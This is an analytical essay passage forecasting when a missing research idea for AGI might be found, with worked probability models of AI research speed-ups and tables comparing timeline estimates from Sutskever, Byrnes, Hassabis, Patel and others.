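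AI would probably speed up the building stage, since much of the work is programming. Inc. Russia reports that Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded in August 2026 to automate research, built its own file system, code-management system and computing scheduler in its first months. It had 43 employees in December. Dean says they are, by some measures, at least ten times as productive as the organisations where the team worked before. But he is describing his own company, and such tools are a small part of building AGI. If AI only halved a two-year building stage, the five-year wait in the example would become four.

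## A worked forecast and the dates researchers give

A forecast for the missing-idea case has to combine the wait without AI, the speed-up from AI and the fixed delays. The example below uses illustrative round numbers, not anyone's estimates, to show how these parts affect one another. Several researchers who think something is missing have also given dates, mostly as personal judgements without a calculation.

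### An uncertain speed-up

Counting from the nine-year-old transformer, Alexander's rule gives this chance of finding the idea at today's pace:

P(found within x years) = x/(9 + x)

The median is 9 years and the 90th percentile is 81 years. If AI makes the search k times as fast from now on, the 9 in the formula becomes 9/k. A speed-up known to be threefold therefore gives a median of 3 years and a 90th percentile of 27 years.

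Nobody knows the speed-up, however. Suppose AI is either a strong researcher, which makes the search five times as fast, or a weak one, which makes no difference, and that both are equally likely. The average speed-up is still three. The chance of finding the idea is now the average of two curves:

P(found within x years) = ½ · x/(1.8 + x) + ½ · x/(9 + x)

This probability reaches one half when x² = 1.8 × 9, so the median is about 4.0 years. The 90th percentile is 46 years. Uncertainty about the speed-up lengthens the whole forecast, even though the average speed-up hasn't changed, because weak help adds more time than strong help saves. If people would need 81 years to find an idea without AI, a threefold speed-up cuts the wait to 27 years. A fivefold speed-up would save another 11 years, but no speed-up would add 54.

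### Why a missing idea makes weak help more likely

The equal chances don't account for the forecaster's assumption that an idea is missing. Research may depend on the ability AI lacks, so a missing idea is some evidence that AI is a weak researcher.

To see how much this could matter, imagine 100 equally likely futures. AI is a strong researcher in 50 of them and a weak one in the other 50. Suppose an idea is missing in 20% of the futures with a strong researcher and in 60% of those with a weak one. The idea is then missing in 10 plus 30, or 40, futures, which matches the 40% chance in the opening example. AI is a strong researcher in only 10 of those 40 futures (25%), compared with 40 of the 60 (67%) where present methods are enough, so strong AI help is less likely when an idea is missing.

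If AI has a 25% chance of making the search five times faster and a 75% chance of not speeding it up, the median search time is about 6.2 years and the 90th percentile is about 63 years. The median is almost a third lower than it would be without AI help, and the 90th percentile is a little over a fifth lower.

The difference grows if the strong researcher is better. Even if it found the idea instantly, the 90th percentile would still be about 58 years, while the median would be 4.5 years, half the median without AI. The very long waits come almost entirely from futures in which AI doesn't help, so making AI better in the other futures doesn't shorten those waits. The futures in which AI doesn't help also become more likely as the search keeps failing. After ten years without success, the chance that AI is a strong researcher drops from 25% to about 10%.

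The 20% and 60% are guesses, and people disagree about how closely the two things are linked. Sutskever's interview with Patel gives some reasons to expect a close link. He expected a company to get diminishing returns from a million copies of him, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". He thinks pretrained models are similar because they learn from the same data. He also says that when experiments contradict him, he relies on a belief about how AI has to work, since a bug may have caused the result. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too soon, perhaps because knowing when to persist depends on the ability AI lacks.

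Patel now argues for a much looser link. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he grants that AI's recent progress in mathematics is mostly in solving stated problems, and quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies care whether a new recipe works, not whether it comes with a theory. Persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might be enough to find one that works.

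Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has an unfinished essay on how somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, when researchers already had attention. If the missing idea is a similar combination of known parts, an AI without deep insight could still be a strong researcher. Suppose an idea is missing in 35% of the futures with a strong AI researcher and in 45% of those with a weak one. The overall chance that an idea is missing is still 40%, but the chance of strong help in those futures is now 44%, and the median search falls to 4.5 years.

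The transformer is a convenient example because we now know which of the many parts available in 2015 were the right ones. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that people could have put wheels on suitcases long before they did, and that confusion about causal inference lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely stay undiscovered for years and then appear suddenly, but his examples show that an idea can be simple in hindsight without being easy to find.

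Patel's argument also needs a way to score candidates. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who thinks turning vague goals into measures an AI can't cheat is most of the work of making AGI. He proposes tests that would suit any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on data up to 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game test is a reasonable test of learning from few examples, but the relativity test would be a poor guide for an automated search because nearly every candidate would fail it completely.

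### Which assumption matters most

Each version of the forecast in the table includes another two years in total for starting the search and building a working system.

| Help from AI | Median search | 90th percentile | Median with delay | 90th percentile with delay | Chance of a working system within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 81 years | 11 years | 83 years | 47% |
| Three times as fast, for certain | 3 years | 27 years | 5 years | 29 years | 73% |
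| Five times as fast or no faster, equal chances | 4.0 years | 46 years | 6.0 years | 48 years | 64% |
| Five times as fast (25%) or no faster (75%) | 6.2 years | 63 years | 8.2 years | 65 years | 56% |

If the forecaster ignores the link between a missing idea and weak AI help, AI raises the chance of finding the idea within ten years from 47% to 64%. Allowing for the link halves that gain. Counted from late 2026, the median date in the last row is early 2035, with a 10% chance that the wait lasts beyond 2090.

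The next table starts from that last row, which has a median of 8.2 years and a 90th percentile of 65 years, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Count from deep learning (16 years) instead of the transformer | 13.0 years | 115 years |
| Count only the four years since the transformer that Sutskever calls research years | 4.8 years | 30 years |
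| Only one large change in three would supply the idea | 20.6 years | 192 years |
| No chance that AI is a strong researcher | 11 years | 83 years |
| 50% chance that AI is a strong researcher | 6.0 years | 48 years |
| A strong researcher makes the search 3 times as fast, not 5 | 8.9 years | 69 years |
| A strong researcher makes the search 10 times as fast, not 5 | 7.5 years | 63 years |
| No delay | 6.2 years | 63 years |
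| A five-year delay | 11.2 years | 68 years |

The forecast depends most on assumptions about how hard the idea is to find, especially the share of large changes that would supply it. In the row for one in three, the rate of large changes is assumed to be constant but unknown, as in Ord's derivation of Alexander's rule, so the search takes three times as long.

The size of the speed-up makes the least difference. Doubling it from 5 to 10 brings the median forward by about eight months, while doubling the chance of getting a speed-up brings it forward by more than two years. Evidence about whether AI helps with this search would therefore improve the forecast more than another estimate of how fast AI research goes as a whole. Longer delays push the median back by their full length but change the 90th percentile by only a small percentage.

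The example assumes that AI help begins at full strength today. If a strong AI researcher were still two years away, the median search time would rise only from 6.2 to 6.6 years, because most of the probability is on futures in which AI doesn't help much.

Whether AI helps the search also depends on whether the people searching have access to the most advanced systems. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* reports comments by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2026. He thinks a small group with that access can finish some highly technical work in weeks that would once have taken experts years, while most professionals see only a modest benefit. His comments don't give a date for AGI. If the people looking for alternatives to present methods work at small laboratories without access to these systems, AI could be good at research and still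 do little for their search.

### Dates from people who think something is missing

In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that a system that can learn as well as a person, and become superhuman as a result, was "5 to 20" years away. He made no allowance for AI speeding up the search. Days later he clarified that scaling would keep improving AI but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His forecast therefore doesn't depend on present methods stalling first.

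Byrnes supports the early end of his 5 to 25 year range by noting that large language models took only five years to go from hardly existing in 2018 to GPT-4. A new method might develop faster, since it wouldn't have to wait for companies to build data centres and train a large pool of experts. He doubts it will take less than five years, based on his own sense of where researchers are now, and he doesn't rule out more than 25.

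Hassabis has moved his dates the most often. In December 2025 he gave a range of five to ten years. By May his forecast was about 2030 or possibly sooner, according to Tom's Guide, and in October he gave 2028 or 2029. The middle of his range moved more than four years earlier in ten months. He has grown more confident partly because of AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. Yet his list of unsolved problems in April also included reasoning, and he thinks AI has to become more consistent. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

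Patel has changed his mind more explicitly about AI help. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote that AI would match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, mainly because he expects AI to automate AI research. Eleven days later he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he expects automated research to supply those abilities.

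| Person | When stated | Time given | Endpoint | What is missing | Does the date count AI help with the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AGI | Continual learning, memory, consistent reasoning | Unclear |
| Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Basic learning abilities | Yes, as the main reason |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years (2030 to 2045) | A system that learns as well as a person | Efficient, human-like learning | No |
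| Byrnes | 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years (2030 to 2050) | The next paradigm | A brain-like learning algorithm | Only as an ordinary research tool |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | 3% to 10% within roughly 10 to 15 years | AGI | Deep understanding and new concepts | Unclear |

The worked example gives a 47% chance of a working system within ten years even without AI help, which is several times Benson-Tilsen's highest figure. Alexander's rule puts a lot of probability on the next few years, but someone who thinks the field hasn't yet understood the problem has no reason to accept that.

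Older statements are harder to compare. In his 2022 exchange with Alexander, Marcus mentions offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by 2029, but Musk didn't reply. The offer shows that Marcus thought AGI by 2029 was less likely than not, but he made it before ChatGPT, and it puts no upper limit on how long he thought AGI would take. In the worked example, the chance of finding the idea and building the system by the end of 2029 is about 16%.

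### Reading the ranges

Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years can be read in different ways. If he meant that the wait has an 80% chance of falling inside it, his 90th percentile is four times his 10th. Byrnes's range, read the same way, gives a ratio of five. A constant hazard rate gives a ratio of about 22, and Alexander's rule gives 81. So on this reading, both men must think the yearly chance of success is low now and will rise considerably, perhaps because researchers are getting closer.

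If each range instead covers only the middle half of the possibilities, Byrnes's fits a constant chance of about 5.5% a year almost exactly, with a median of 12 years. Sutskever's fits about 6% a year, with a median of 11. Both rates are close to the 5% in the opening examples, and both ranges leave a 25% chance that the wait is longer than the upper figure. Neither has said which reading is right, and Byrnes's "probably" is consistent with either.

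The dates in the table are all for an AI with certain abilities, but the abilities also differ. Patel has the most demanding endpoint and one of the earliest dates, so he would presumably expect ordinary AGI even sooner. Sutskever's date is for a whole system, while Byrnes's is for a paradigm. If building the system takes two years after the idea is found, Sutskever's range for finding the idea is 3 to 18 years. None of the dates is for the AI's effects on the world or for the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, which Mowshowitz lists as other possible endpoints.

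Patel's change of mind is a better guide to the effect of AI help than the gap between his date and Byrnes's. Byrnes wrote in 2025, before much of the evidence that persuaded Patel, and the two expect different things to be missing. Patel went from most of a decade to three or four years, roughly halving the wait, while still believing that models lack basic learning abilities. This shows only how much AI help matters in Patel's judgement. He also spent those months watching AI solve hard mathematical problems, which may have changed his view of how much is missing.

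Patel gives enough detail to apply the worked example to his view. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart, so the speed-up is about sixfold. He thinks AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away. If the search continues at today's pace for two years and then goes six times as fast, a search that would have taken 9 years takes 3.2. The median date for finding the idea is then early 2030, and the 90th percentile is 2042. If AI that good arrives within a few months, the median moves to 2028. Patel's date is therefore a reasonable central estimate if AI is certain to speed up the search for the missing idea, but even then the search could take much longer.

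People who expect slower progress overall can still give the early years a high chance. In a debate with Kokotajlo, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A constant yearly chance with a median of 2040 would give only about 10% before 2029. The two events aren't identical, but his numbers resemble the worked example, where AI either speeds things up a great deal or leaves a long wait. Erdil isn't in the table because the wait he expects need not come from a missing idea.

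Recent experience favours early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. If the same rule held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. But Todd's own earlier forecast mainly claimed that pretraining, reinforcement learning and the other current sources of progress would keep working through 2028. Forecasters who underestimated that kind of progress could still be right, or too optimistic, about how long it takes to find an idea that current methods can't supply.
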